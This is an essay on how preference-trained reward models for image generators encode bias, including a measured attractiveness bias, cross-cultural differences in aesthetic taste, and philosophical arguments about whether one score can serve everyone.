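Attractiveness was the strongest correlate of the scores from four of the five models of human preference. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are retrained versions of CLIP, and plain CLIP didn't show the pattern, so the preference data probably introduced it. More specific captions, which a language model wrote for each image, generally weakened the correlation with attractiveness but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

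ImageReward's instructions to annotators emphasised fidelity. The annotators also wrote descriptions and gave numerical ratings before ranking the images, which may have made them look more carefully. Mannering and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its underlying network and training images. The experiment with the two instructions is better evidence that wording matters, because the participants ranked images from the same collection.

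Editing a face to look more attractive can accidentally change other things, including image quality. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real images. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in two sets of faces, CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500. In a regression that gradually discarded the weaker of CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes, "attractive" remained much longer than any other. Attractiveness is therefore an important influence on HPSv3's scores, but a correlation of 0.35 leaves about 88% of their variation unexplained.

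### Younger and more feminine faces

An image generator tuned with reward model scores can raise its reward by changing the people it depicts. Mannering and colleagues tuned one generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore, and trained a program to predict the attractiveness of faces on a scale from 0 to 1. The average predicted score rose during both runs, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. The PickScore run also often changed non-white faces into white ones.

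They found a similar shift when they left the generator unchanged and adjusted only its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. In a test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, according to a classifier. Most faces kept the same gender and age group, but nearly all that changed age group became younger.

A general preference for women's faces may contribute to this. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) describes an analysis of more than 1.5 million ratings by over 28,500 people, who on average rated women's faces as more attractive than men's across cultures and age groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Across Cultures Find Women's Faces to Be More Attractive Than Men's*, the ratings came from 52 earlier studies covering 76 countries. If a reward model learns from people with this preference to favour attractive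 faces, making a man's face more feminine is one way to increase the score.

The shift can also override what the user asked for. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15. Twenty steps of adjustment to raise the HPSv2.1 score increased that average to 0.87. For a second generator, SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward model had the prompt and should have favoured images that matched it, but its score rose as the faces matched it less. A user who wants a plain or weathered character for a story could therefore get a conventionally attractive one.

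The exact values depend on the attractiveness predictor, which agreed with CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. Those labels record the opinions of particular annotators, and people elsewhere might label some faces differently. Still, the change from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large for a small error in the predictor to explain.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct existing reward models. Their aim was for the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it; whether attractiveness should count towards a reward at all is a separate choice for the developer. They added a simple adjustment:

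$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Here $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and $\hat S$ is the corrected score. If $\beta_0$ is −2, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 loses one point more than one at 0.4. The constant $\beta_1$ moves all scores up or down by the same amount.

To choose the two constants, the researchers minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\|S-\hat S\|^2+\lambda I(A;\hat S)$$

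The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second, called mutual information, measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its corrected score, and is zero when the two are independent. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the dependence but also changes the scores more.

The test of the method used 50,000 faces from five generators, with prompts that didn't mention attractiveness. For each combination of generator and reward model, 1,000 images were used to set the constants and the other 9,000 to check the result. The correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

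The original correlations here are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the higher ones from the editing experiment, where the researchers changed one attribute at a time and used one generic caption. The correction takes little compute, but it depends on a program that predicts attractiveness, and those predictions reflect the taste of the people who labelled the program's training data. If attractive faces also happen to be better rendered, the correction could remove some legitimate credit for quality. A lower correlation alone doesn't show that the corrected scores predict people's judgments of fidelity any better.

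Better instructions can reduce the problem earlier, while raters are choosing, but asking about fidelity didn't remove it. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal it, because they can agree on a judgment they weren't asked to make. If nine out of ten raters choose the same portrait when a developer asks which has the higher fidelity, they may all have chosen the more attractive person. Raters in another country who find the same person attractive could repeat the mistake.

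## Composition, landscapes and artworks

Composition is the arrangement of a picture within its frame. Two portraits generated from the same prompt can show the same person in the same light, but one may fill the frame with the face while the other shows a small figure in a large room. Most cross-cultural research on composition compares East Asia with North America.

### How much background to include

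The best-known comparison is *Culture and aesthetic preference*, a 2008 paper by the psychologist Takahiko Masuda and three colleagues. It analyses historical art in museums, examines landscapes that people drew and portraits that they photographed, and tests which portrait photographs people prefer.

According to the summary by Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) in *Culture and the Mind*, East Asian landscape paintings had much higher horizons than Western ones. A high horizon gives a view from above and leaves more room for the ground and the things on it. The people in East Asian portraits also took up less of the picture than those in Western ones.

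Students' own pictures differed in similar ways. East Asians drew higher horizons than Americans and zoomed out to include more of the surroundings when photographing a person. According to the CUNY textbook chapter *Culture and Vision*, the East Asian participants came from China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

The third part is the most relevant to reward models because it tested what people like rather than what they make. In it, Americans preferred large figures with small backgrounds and East Asians preferred the opposite, according to *Background check*, a later paper on comics. If a rater pool had equal numbers of both groups with equally strong preferences, a reward model could learn that framing doesn't matter, even though both groups care about it.

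Masuda and his co-authors attribute the difference to habits of attention. They argue that Western thought, going back to ancient Greece, treats objects as independent, while East Asian traditions such as Confucianism and Taoism emphasise how things relate to their surroundings. In their view, Westerners therefore attend more to the main object and East Asians more to the context. The evidence about attention is mixed. Trawinski cites two studies that support this account and three that question it.

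The difference in horizon height has held up best. In *Examining cultural drifts in artworks through history and development*, Nand, Masuda and colleagues (2014) measured the horizons in 619 Japanese and 761 European landscapes from the 17th to the 20th century. The horizon was on average 62.6% of the way up the Japanese pictures and 48.5% of the way up the European ones. If the heights follow bell curves, a random Japanese landscape has a higher horizon than a random European one about 71% of the time.

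The gap in horizon height between Japanese and European paintings changed over time. Horizons in Japanese paintings dropped in the second half of the 19th century, when the government promoted Western methods and opened an art school with European teachers. European horizons rose after 1900, which Nand and colleagues attribute to Japanese influence and to painters' rejection of traditional perspective. Between 1900 and 1949 the two groups of paintings did not differ significantly, but the difference returned after 1950. Because the difference is not stable, it is a poor candidate for a fixed setting in a group score.

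Nand and colleagues also asked secondary school students to draw a landscape in ten minutes. The average horizon was at 58.6% of the picture's height for 196 Japanese students and 45.8% for 168 Canadians. The difference persisted at university but was smaller. In another task, students made landscapes from ready-made paper pieces. If Japanese students generally include more context, they should use more pieces, but at secondary school they used no more than the Canadians. The higher horizon was therefore a more consistent result than the larger number of objects. Masuda took part in both the original work and this replication. Neither horizon result shows what people prefer to look at.

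*Cultural Differences in Aesthetic Preferences*, by Chiu, Yoon and colleagues, tested a related prediction. If Westerners ignore context, the room around a piece of furniture should affect their ratings of it less than it affects East Asians' ratings. The study showed 171 European Americans and 107 East Asians, most of them in Taiwan, computer-made pictures of furniture in a suitable room, in an unsuitable one such as a garage, or on a white background.

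When participants rated the beauty of the item itself on a seven-point scale, an unsuitable room lowered the average by 0.41 points among the Americans and 0.31 among the East Asians, compared with a suitable room. The difference between the groups was not significant. When participants rated the whole picture, the unsuitable room lowered the average by 1.57 points among the Americans and 1.28 among the East Asians, and this difference was significant. Chiu and colleagues conclude that East Asians tolerate mismatched settings better. The results are compatible with East Asians having a greater interest in context, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans judge an object on its own.

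### Position and direction

Composition also includes where the subject is placed and which way it faces. Gardner (2011) studied both in *Aesthetics of spatial composition*, using single objects, such as people, cars and animals, in a rectangular frame. In experiments Gardner published with Stephen Palmer and Thomas Wickens in 2008, viewers liked front-facing objects best at or near the centre. When an object faced sideways, they preferred it to face into the picture rather than out of it. The same preferences appeared whether people chose between two pictures, moved an object themselves or took their own photographs.

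These results held when the method changed, but the experiments took place in California and did not compare cultures. They also used a single object on a plain background, so we can't infer from the preference for the centre where a figure should stand in a landscape, where the surroundings have to be balanced too.

A preference for pictures that face left or right could depend on reading direction. In 2000, Sylvie Chokron and Maria De Agostini showed French and Israeli participants mirror-image pairs of pictures. The French participants, who read from left to right, tended to prefer pictures that faced or moved to the right, while the Israeli participants, who read Hebrew from right to left, tended to prefer those that faced or moved to the left. A universal left–right bias can't explain this reversal on its own. However, the two groups differed in more than reading direction, and there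 is less evidence for this effect than for the difference in horizons.

Developers of image models often add mirrored copies of their pictures to get more training data. If they do this with preference pairs and keep the original labels, the reward model learns to score a picture and its mirror image alike. That would prevent it from favouring the reading direction of most of its raters, but also from learning a particular group's preference about direction.

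### Why people agree more about landscapes than buildings

Agreement also depends on what a picture shows. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared preferences for images of faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. In their first experiment, each participant judged one kind of image. Preferences for faces and landscapes contained a high proportion of shared taste, while preferences for building exteriors, interiors and artworks differed strongly between individuals.

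The second experiment had the same participants judge both landscapes and building exteriors, so differences between groups of people couldn't affect the comparison. Participants agreed with each other significantly more about the landscapes. Their ratings of the two kinds of image did not differ in reliability, so the lower agreement about buildings reflects stable differences in taste rather than careless or inconsistent rating.

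In the research described in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants rated how pleasing they found each image and, in another task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen for longer. Agreement was highest for faces in both tasks, followed by landscapes. The institute adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. This overstates the disagreement, because it would require people's tastes to be opposed, whereas low agreement means only that one person's taste is a poor predictor of another's. Even for the abstract paintings in Vienna, two women's ratings had a weak positive correlation.

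Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter for everyone's behaviour in similar ways. Our judgements of them can affect whom we approach and where we go. Art and architecture don't matter to everyone in the same way, so people draw on their own varied experiences when judging them.

This explanation does not easily account for interiors. Preferences for them were highly individual, even though most people spend far more time in rooms than in mountain valleys and choosing a home has large consequences. Another possible explanation is that people make buildings and artworks for different tastes. An architect may design a bare concrete house for a client who loves concrete, knowing that many others will dislike it, whereas nobody designed a natural lake to please a particular group. A collection of buildings would then contain more divisive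 images than a collection of lakes, even if viewers judged both in the same way.

The choice of images could also affect how much people agree, since they agree less about images with similar average appeal. Researchers could test this by choosing sets of landscapes and buildings with the same spread in average appeal.

The mix of subjects in a test affects a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose a perfect single score predicted 75% of choices between landscapes and 64% of choices between buildings, borrowing the limits calculated earlier for faces and abstract paintings. Its accuracy would be about 73% on a test with 80% landscapes and 20% buildings, and about 66% if those proportions were reversed. Developers should therefore compare accuracies separately for each kind of subject.

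### The savanna hypothesis

According to the savanna hypothesis, a more specific evolutionary explanation, humans inherited a preference for landscapes of open grassland with scattered trees and water because our ancestors evolved in such places in Africa. An open view would have helped them spot food and danger, and trees would have offered shelter.

In a 1982 study, John Balling and John Falk showed Americans of different ages photographs of several natural environments. Eight-year-olds liked savanna best, although they had never lived in one. Older participants liked familiar forests about as much as savanna. Balling and Falk took this as evidence of an inborn preference that experience later modifies. But the children could have seen savannas in books or on television, so they may have had some experience of them.

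The hypothesis has had less support in wider samples. In 2018, Caroline Hägerhäll and colleagues tested the related claim that people everywhere like half-open landscapes. They asked two groups of Swedish students and five indigenous communities, in the Malay Peninsula, Suriname, Timor and Colombia, to choose between computer-generated scenes with different amounts of vegetation. All five communities preferred the densest vegetation. Only one group, Swedish students of landscape architecture, showed a clear preference for half-open scenes. This result is strong evidence against a universal preference for open landscapes, though people may well share a liking for some landscapes.

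A general liking for landscape pictures isn't strong evidence for the savanna hypothesis. In the 1990s, the artists Komar and Melamid commissioned polls in ten countries about taste in paintings, and the most popular choice was an idealised blue landscape. But a blue landscape need not look like a savanna, and people in all ten countries may have seen similar scenes on calendars and postcards.

### Chinese and Western paintings

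Paintings let researchers separate a picture's subject from its artistic tradition. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art*, asked 23 Chinese students and 23 students from North America and Europe to rate the beauty of 120 paintings from 1 to 8. Half of the paintings were Chinese and half were Western, and each set was split evenly between landscapes and scenes of several people doing something.

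Western painters since the Renaissance have often used linear perspective, in which parallel lines converge and the viewer seems to stand at one fixed point. Chinese landscape painters instead stacked near and distant things up the height of a scroll, so the viewer's position seems to move. The viewer can feel above a valley in one part of the picture and below a mountain in another.

Chinese and Western students each preferred paintings from their own tradition. Chinese students gave Chinese paintings an average of 5.18 and Western ones 4.72, while Western students gave Western paintings 4.78 and Chinese ones 4.36. Both groups also preferred landscapes to scenes with people, by 1.20 points for Western paintings and 0.60 for Chinese ones. On average, subject therefore made about twice as much difference to the ratings as tradition.

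The preference for landscapes did not differ significantly between the two groups of students. If we assume that it was exactly the same, the published averages imply these approximate ratings:

| Paintings | Chinese students | Western students |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese landscapes | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Western landscapes | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Chinese scenes with people | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Western scenes with people | 4.1 | 4.2 |

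Chinese and Western students both ranked landscapes from either tradition above scenes with people. Within each subject, each group preferred its own tradition, although some of the gaps are small. The Chinese students' preference was stronger for scenes with people, and the Western students' was stronger for landscapes.

This helps explain a follow-up that at first looks like a partial failure to replicate. In *Aesthetic Experiences Across Cultures*, Yang, Silveira and colleagues (2019) showed 21 Chinese and 21 Western landscapes from the same collection to 16 Europeans and 15 Chinese people in Munich. On a seven-point scale, the Europeans rated the Western landscapes clearly more beautiful (5.00 against 4.32). The Chinese participants rated the two traditions about equally (4.73 for Chinese landscapes and 4.61 for Western ones). These gaps of 0.68 and 0.12 are close to the 0.7 and 0.2 in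 the table. Living in Germany may also have made the Chinese participants more used to Western art.

Bao and colleagues propose that art from one's own culture supports a feeling of identity. Familiarity is a simpler explanation, but the Munich ratings test it only weakly. The Europeans preferred Western landscapes but did not find them significantly more familiar, and the Chinese participants found Chinese landscapes more familiar but not significantly more beautiful. However, participants were asked whether they had seen a particular painting before, and someone can grow up with a style without having seen a given example of it.

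Neither study shows that perspective itself caused the preferences, because Chinese and Western paintings also differ in materials, colour, brushwork and the amount of empty space. To isolate perspective, researchers would need pictures of the same scene in the same style with different viewpoints. Image generators could now help to make these.

### Indian and Western viewers

People don't always prefer art from their own tradition. *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation* reports an online experiment in which 45 Indian and 47 Western participants rated 35 paintings for beauty, from 1 to 5, and for how much they liked them. About half the paintings were by Indian artists and half by Western artists. Both sets included abstract works and representational ones, which show recognisable things.

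Both groups rated the Indian paintings higher. The odds of a beauty rating above any given point on the scale were about 2.9 times as high for Indian paintings as for Western ones. Neither group showed any sign of favouring its own culture's paintings. With so few paintings, the general preference for Indian ones may reflect the particular works chosen, but the selection can't easily explain why the two groups agreed.

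The selection of paintings is a more likely reason for the difference from the Chinese and Western study. The researchers chose Indian and Western works that earlier raters had found similar in familiarity, complexity and emotional effect. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may remove the features that make people prefer their own tradition. Participants also had difficulty telling which tradition the paintings came from. They correctly identified only 55% of the Indian paintings and 70% of the Western ones, where guessing would give 50%.

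The same paper describes an experiment with videos of ballet and Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance. Participants could tell the two apart more than 90% of the time, but only Western participants without dance training preferred their home tradition. Recognizing the tradition might therefore matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the results for paintings hardly changed when the researchers sorted the works by where each participant thought they came from.

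Expertise had different effects in the two cultures. Experts were people who worked in art or had a master's degree in a related field. Indian experts and non-experts both preferred representational paintings to abstract ones, as did Western non-experts, but Western experts did not. Training seems to weaken the preference for recognisable subjects in the West, as earlier Western studies had found, but the gap between Indian experts and non-experts was not significant.

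One possible reason is that Indian art students learn a great deal about Western art, while Western students may learn little about Indian art. The researchers treat the difference between cultures as an exploratory finding because the sample was too small to test it properly. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that art experts in different countries share one taste, or that their judgments are a more refined version of what the public likes.

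### Japanese and German speakers

The newest of these studies, *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art using machine learning analysis* (Mikuni, Spee and colleagues, 2024), examined which qualities of a painting are associated with beauty. Japanese students in Tokyo (102) and German-speaking students in Vienna (83) rated 54 Western paintings, divided equally among portraits, landscapes and still lifes. Besides beauty, they rated 17 qualities on sliders, such as harmony, brushwork and mood.

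The researchers then trained a model for each group to predict a person's beauty rating from that person's ratings of the qualities. In both groups, paintings seemed more beautiful when viewers found them harmonious, colourful and positive in mood. Fine brushwork, soft colours and realistic content went with higher beauty ratings mainly among Japanese participants, while emotional content mattered mainly to German speakers. As mentioned earlier, complexity mattered to both groups but in opposite directions.

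Because every painting was Western, the study can't show whether either group prefers its own tradition. The Japanese participants took part online on their own laptops because of the pandemic, while the German speakers used a standard monitor in a laboratory. The difference in screens could have affected judgments of colour and fine detail.

The models explained only 22% of the variation in beauty ratings for the Japanese group and 21% for the German-speaking group. Even these figures may overstate how much the qualities influence beauty ratings. Someone who already likes a painting may rate it as more harmonious, just as raters who find a person attractive may rate the picture's quality higher. An experiment that changed a painting's harmony or brushwork would give better evidence of whether these qualities affect beauty ratings.

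The result for complexity is also hard to reconcile with broad theories about East Asian taste. Researchers have used Masuda's account of attention to context to explain why East Asians include more information in drawings and web pages. Mikuni and colleagues attribute the Japanese preference for simple paintings to Zen ideas and the use of empty space. These explanations could both be correct, because a small figure in an empty landscape has a lot of background and little detail. But together they can explain a preference for either more or less information, so they can accommodate almost any result. A developer would learn more by asking Japanese users about the kind of picture in question.

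### Subject and manner

In these studies, people from different cultures often like the same kinds of subject but disagree about how to depict them. Chinese and Western students both preferred landscapes to scenes with people, and Indian and Western non-experts both preferred recognisable subjects to abstract ones. Many disagreements were about the artist's tradition, the level of detail or the brushwork. This pattern has exceptions, since the Indian and Western groups both preferred the Indian paintings, and Western experts did not share the preference for recognisable subjects.

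Agreement about which subjects are beautiful is weak evidence of how often raters from two countries will choose the same image in a preference pair used to train a reward model, because both images come from the same prompt. If the prompt is "a village by a river", both images will usually show a village by a river. The raters then choose between two ways of showing the village, perhaps from above with muted colours or at eye level with vivid ones, rather than between a landscape and a crowd, where they might have agreed.

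## Deciding which judgments can share one score

Suppose one rater prefers a picture of a village by a river seen from above in muted colours, and another prefers one at eye level in vivid colours. A reward model that gives each picture a single score has to rank the two pictures the same way for both raters. That would be easy to defend if one rater had made a mistake, but otherwise the developer needs another reason to use the same score for both. Philosophers and sociologists have disagreed for centuries about whether one person's taste can set a standard for another's, and their answers lead to different choices about whom to recruit as raters and what to ask them.

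### Better judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty is a feeling in the viewer and not a quality of the object. He still thinks some people's feelings are a better guide than others', because some people notice more. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

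Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true judges", who he thinks are rare. A true judge has good sense, an eye for fine detail, practice in the art, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

Hume thinks good judges can differ without either being at fault. Some differences come from temperament, which can change with age. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Other differences come from the customs of an age or country. People enjoy characters who resemble those around them, so Hume thinks comedy often doesn't appeal to people in another age or country. Applying his view to a reward model would mean trusting the careful rater when the other has missed a detail, and using separate scores for each person when raters differ in temperament and for each group when they differ in custom.

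The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a common objection that Hume's standard is circular. If we identify the best art by asking true judges, we can't also identify true judges by their love of the best art. Hume can avoid the circle by choosing judges for their five qualities, but then someone has to decide whose eye is fine enough and which comparisons are relevant. His best reply is that these are questions of fact, on which people can produce evidence. This works well when a rater notices a sixth finger on a hand, because anyone can count the fingers, but less well when a rater finds a painting cold, because there is no similar fact for others to check.

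Freedom from prejudice is also hard to establish. Hume himself wrote that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, which treats unfamiliarity with European art as a lack of taste. His own rule requires a critic to judge a work from the position of its intended audience, so a European would have to learn a good deal about Indian painting before judging it. Expertise doesn't guarantee a common standard either, since Indian and Western art experts differed over abstract painting.

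### A demand for agreement

Kant, in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, a modern selection from his book of 1790, separates the beautiful from the merely pleasant. Someone who calls Canary wine pleasant will accept being corrected to "pleasant to me", but Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a house or a poem "beautiful for me". Someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree, without predicting that they will. Kant bases this demand on the idea that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning it doesn't depend on wanting the object or gaining from it. If nothing private explains the pleasure, the viewer can expect it of other people too.

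Kant distinguishes how many people agree from whether anyone can demand agreement. Nearly everyone might like the same wine and still have no right to criticise the person who doesn't. Most preference data seem to concern the pleasant in Kant's sense, since a user who clicks the image they "personally prefer" isn't demanding that anyone else agree. Asking raters about beauty instead might not change the data much, because according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ratings of pleasure, liking and beauty are so closely related that researchers can hardly tell them apart.

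Few people make Kant's demand when researchers ask them directly. In the 19-country survey by Cova and colleagues, 7% of participants said only one side of a dispute about beauty was correct, 41% said both were, and 52% said neither was, because correctness didn't apply. The share who thought only one side was correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia, where the sample consisted of 200 students in India and Indonesia. Participants who gave this answer were also less certain of it than the others were of theirs.

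The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) argues that such answers show people's theories about taste, not how they judge. Someone can tick "neither is correct" and still argue that a film was terrible. This is a reasonable doubt about one survey question, but the claim about what people do in practice needs evidence too. The entry also rejects Kant's explanation of why we can legitimately demand that others agree with our judgments, which appeals to a harmonious interplay of imagination and understanding that all humans share. Without that explanation, a developer who accepts the demand still doesn't know whose judgment everyone ought to share.

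### Disagreement without mistakes

Relativists hold that a judgment of taste can be right from one person's standpoint and wrong from another's. Their main evidence is faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines this as a case in which two people disagree, neither has made a mistake, and neither would improve their position by giving up their belief. If Ana says the round vase is beautiful and Ben says it isn't, both may have looked carefully and both may be right to keep their view. But if they disagree about how many handles it has, at least one of them has made a mistake and should look again.

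A difficulty for relativists is that people don't usually stop at stating their preferences. *Disputing Taste* points out that disputes about art focus on the object and turn into long exchanges in which people offer and withdraw reasons. Ana may show Ben how the curve of the vase continues into the handle, and he may come to like it. A theory that says only that neither was at fault doesn't explain why that conversation was worth having. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that faultless disagreement is compatible with realism, the view that claims about beauty describe how things are. If so, such disagreements would not be enough to establish relativism.

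A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a generator that makes one picture for both Ana and Ben has to give the vase one shape even if neither of them is wrong. But relativism changes how we should describe a reward model's errors. When Ben picks the image with the lower score, the model has failed to predict his choice, and we can't conclude anything from that about the quality of his taste.

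### Taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was more suspicious of shared standards. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of French people from the 1960s to argue that taste follows class and education, and that people use it to mark their social position. The surveys asked, for example, whether a sunset, a cabbage or the bark of a tree could make a beautiful photograph. People with more education were more likely to say yes to the cabbage and the bark. He thought "good taste" was largely the taste of people with enough social standing to get others to accept it as good.

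In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall apply a related argument from feminist philosophy to computer models of image aesthetics. They quote the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who warns that standards for pleasure tend to come from people "who were already culturally accredited". Schuhmann chose an aesthetic predictor according to its builders' own taste, which fits this description.

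Class and education probably influence some preferences. In the study of websites, people without a high school education preferred much more colourful pages than people with PhDs did. But Goree and colleagues found that age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict when 165 Americans' choices between photographs would match an existing set of aesthetic scores. A model that also included features of the images explained only 2.3% of the variation. Most participants came through a mailing list at one research university, so the study could easily have missed differences between classes.

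The best reply to Bourdieu is that the social origin of a preference doesn't determine its merit. Education may teach people to admire what their teachers admire, but it may also teach them to notice when a shadow falls the wrong way. French class distinctions also can't explain why Hadza hunter-gatherers and British internet users both tend to choose symmetrical faces. Still, his argument gives developers a good reason to check whose preferences a score reflects before calling it "quality".

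### A default for someone who has said nothing

A single score can still be defended as a default for new users, although none of these arguments identifies a taste that a developer could impose on everyone. When a new user asks an image generator for "a vase", it has to produce one without any information about that person's taste. If 64% of people prefer a round vase, making a round one will disappoint fewer users than choosing at random. The developer can use this default without claiming that round vases are better or that the other 36% are wrong.

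This defence covers only a default. It weakens once the user gives more information, whether by asking for an angular vase, rejecting three round ones or choosing a different style. It also depends on counting all disappointments equally. If 60 people slightly prefer one image and 40 strongly dislike it, the majority's choice may do more harm than good, and ordinary preference pairs can't show this.

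The larger problem is who gets disappointed. Suppose 80% of users come from Northam and 20% from Southam, where 73% and 27% of people respectively prefer the round vase. The table shows how often users would get the vase they like less:

| How the generator chooses | Northam | Southam | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By a single score | 27% | 73% | 36% |
| By a score for each town | 27% | 27% | 27% |

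The single score is a clear improvement on average, but for people in Southam it is worse than tossing a coin. These errors don't even out over time as random ones would, because the generator makes the same choice whenever roundness and symmetry conflict. A smaller minority is even easier to overlook. If Southam had 5% of the users, the overall disappointment rate would fall to 29%, but people in Southam would still be disappointed 73% of the time.

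Goree and colleagues looked for unequal results of this kind in real data. Their participants chose which of two photographs they enjoyed more, or gave one of three other answers, such as enjoying both, which the researchers counted as no preference. The researchers then used the existing scores to predict each response. The predictions were right 42.7% of the time on average, but accuracy for individual participants ranged from 29% to 57.5% and was worse than random guessing for 12 of them. Goree and colleagues conclude that no single set of scores would work well for everyone.

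The range of individual results is weak evidence that the old scores suited some people better than others, because each result appears to rest on only 80 pairs. If the scores had predicted everyone's choices equally well, at 42.7%, chance alone would have spread the results of 165 people from about 28% to 57%. The experiment does show that the old scores predicted new people's choices poorly. Measuring a minority's losses properly would take many more choices per person, or results pooled within groups.

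### How a small preference can dominate

A single score can also make pictures more alike, even when the preference behind it is weak. Suppose 60% of people prefer warm light to cool light in pictures of a street. The Bradley–Terry score gap is then only 0.41, but a generator that maximises the score would use warm light every time.

Many tuning methods limit this effect by penalising the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $p_0$ is the share of pictures that originally had warm light and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives a new share $p$ that satisfies

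$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{warm}}-r_{\text{cool}}}{\beta}\right)$$

If half the pictures have warm light to begin with, a penalty of 1 raises that share to 60%, the same as the share of people who prefer it. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 69%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 98%. The reward model can be perfectly accurate in all three cases. The pictures become more alike because the developer optimises the score more strongly.

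As Mannering and colleagues raised the reward scores of pictures of faces, the faces became younger and more feminine. The experiments measured particular traits, not the overall variety of the pictures, but a generator that keeps moving faces towards the same traits will lose some of that variety.

Komar and Melamid's art project suggests where popular taste can lead. After their polls, they painted a "Most Wanted" picture for each of the ten countries. Dutton (2002), in *Aesthetic Universals*, notes that the paintings tended to resemble each other and ordinary calendar art. The American one showed George Washington, children and a hippopotamus beside a lake. The artists were partly joking, so the similarity illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

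The philosopher Arthur Danto thought calendars might explain the poll's results. Kenyans preferred something like a realistic American landscape to any recognisably African style, and many of them had calendars at home. Dutton replies that this leaves open why calendars everywhere show such landscapes, and suggests people evolved to prefer them. If Danto is right, generated images could shape taste in the same way. People would see more of whatever scored well, come to like it, and then give ratings that seemed to confirm the score. Goree and colleagues describe a similar worry as the "computational construction of taste".

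Repetition can also make people tired of a style. Dutton describes research by the psychologist Colin Martindale, who argued that boredom with familiar forms drives artistic change in every culture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of more than 250 studies in which liking rose until people had seen a stimulus about 30 or 40 times, then fell. Those studies repeated the same stimulus, so the threshold may not apply to different pictures in one style. Still, a rater who compares two images once has no chance to get bored, so a reward model trained on such comparisons can't learn that people tire of golden sunsets after seeing many of them.

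### Three tests

These costs suggest three questions to ask before giving a judgment a single score.

The *group test* is whether groups agree nearly as well as the reliability of their ratings allows. It guards against minorities consistently losing out. The measure is the correlation between two groups' average ratings, corrected for noise. It is easier to interpret when converted to the share of random pairs that the groups' true averages would put in opposite orders, using the same formula that gave the accuracy limits earlier. A corrected correlation of 0.90, which the 45-country ratings of faces imply, corresponds to reversals in about 14% of pairs. A correlation of 0.68, the value for African and Scottish judgments of faces, corresponds to 26%. No statistical rule determines how many reversals are acceptable. A developer might tolerate 14% for wallpaper but not for pictures of people.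 Passing the test doesn't show that groups nobody compared would agree.

The *noise test* asks whether the disagreement that remains within groups is mostly noise. If it is, even a perfect personal score could hardly do better than a shared one. The relevant quantity is the stable part of that disagreement:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_e}$$

In the Vienna data, private taste accounted for 59% of the remaining disagreement about faces and 67% about abstract paintings. It accounted for only about 27% in the ratings of first impressions by people in 45 countries, although those ratings cover many traits besides attractiveness. A judgment that fails the noise test can still have a single score as its default, because the developer can't know a new user's private taste, but the failure shows that this taste would be worth learning.

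In the *purpose test*, the developer decides whether the reward should promote the shared judgment. The developer can't decide this from ratings, because people may agree for reasons unrelated to picture quality, or may agree on a demeaning stereotype. The developer has to consider what the raters were supposed to judge, what users are asking for, and how the people depicted are affected when a generator produces more of the pictures that score well.

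Hume similarly thought critics should forgive a poem for the unfamiliar customs of its time, but not for presenting cruelty as admirable. He was also confident that his own society's morals gave him grounds to fault both Homer and the Koran, which shows the danger of leaving this judgment to one person. Developers who apply the purpose test impose their own values, so they should state their reasons openly enough for the people affected to object.

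### Why agreement about faces isn't enough

How well groups agree about facial attractiveness depends on which groups a researcher compares, but even perfect agreement wouldn't make attractiveness a good thing to reward.

Raters' responses to the person in a picture influenced their ratings even when they had to judge fidelity. Kant's idea of interest describes this well, because the response to the person gets mixed up with the judgment of the picture. A reward that includes this response can also work against the user, as it did when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

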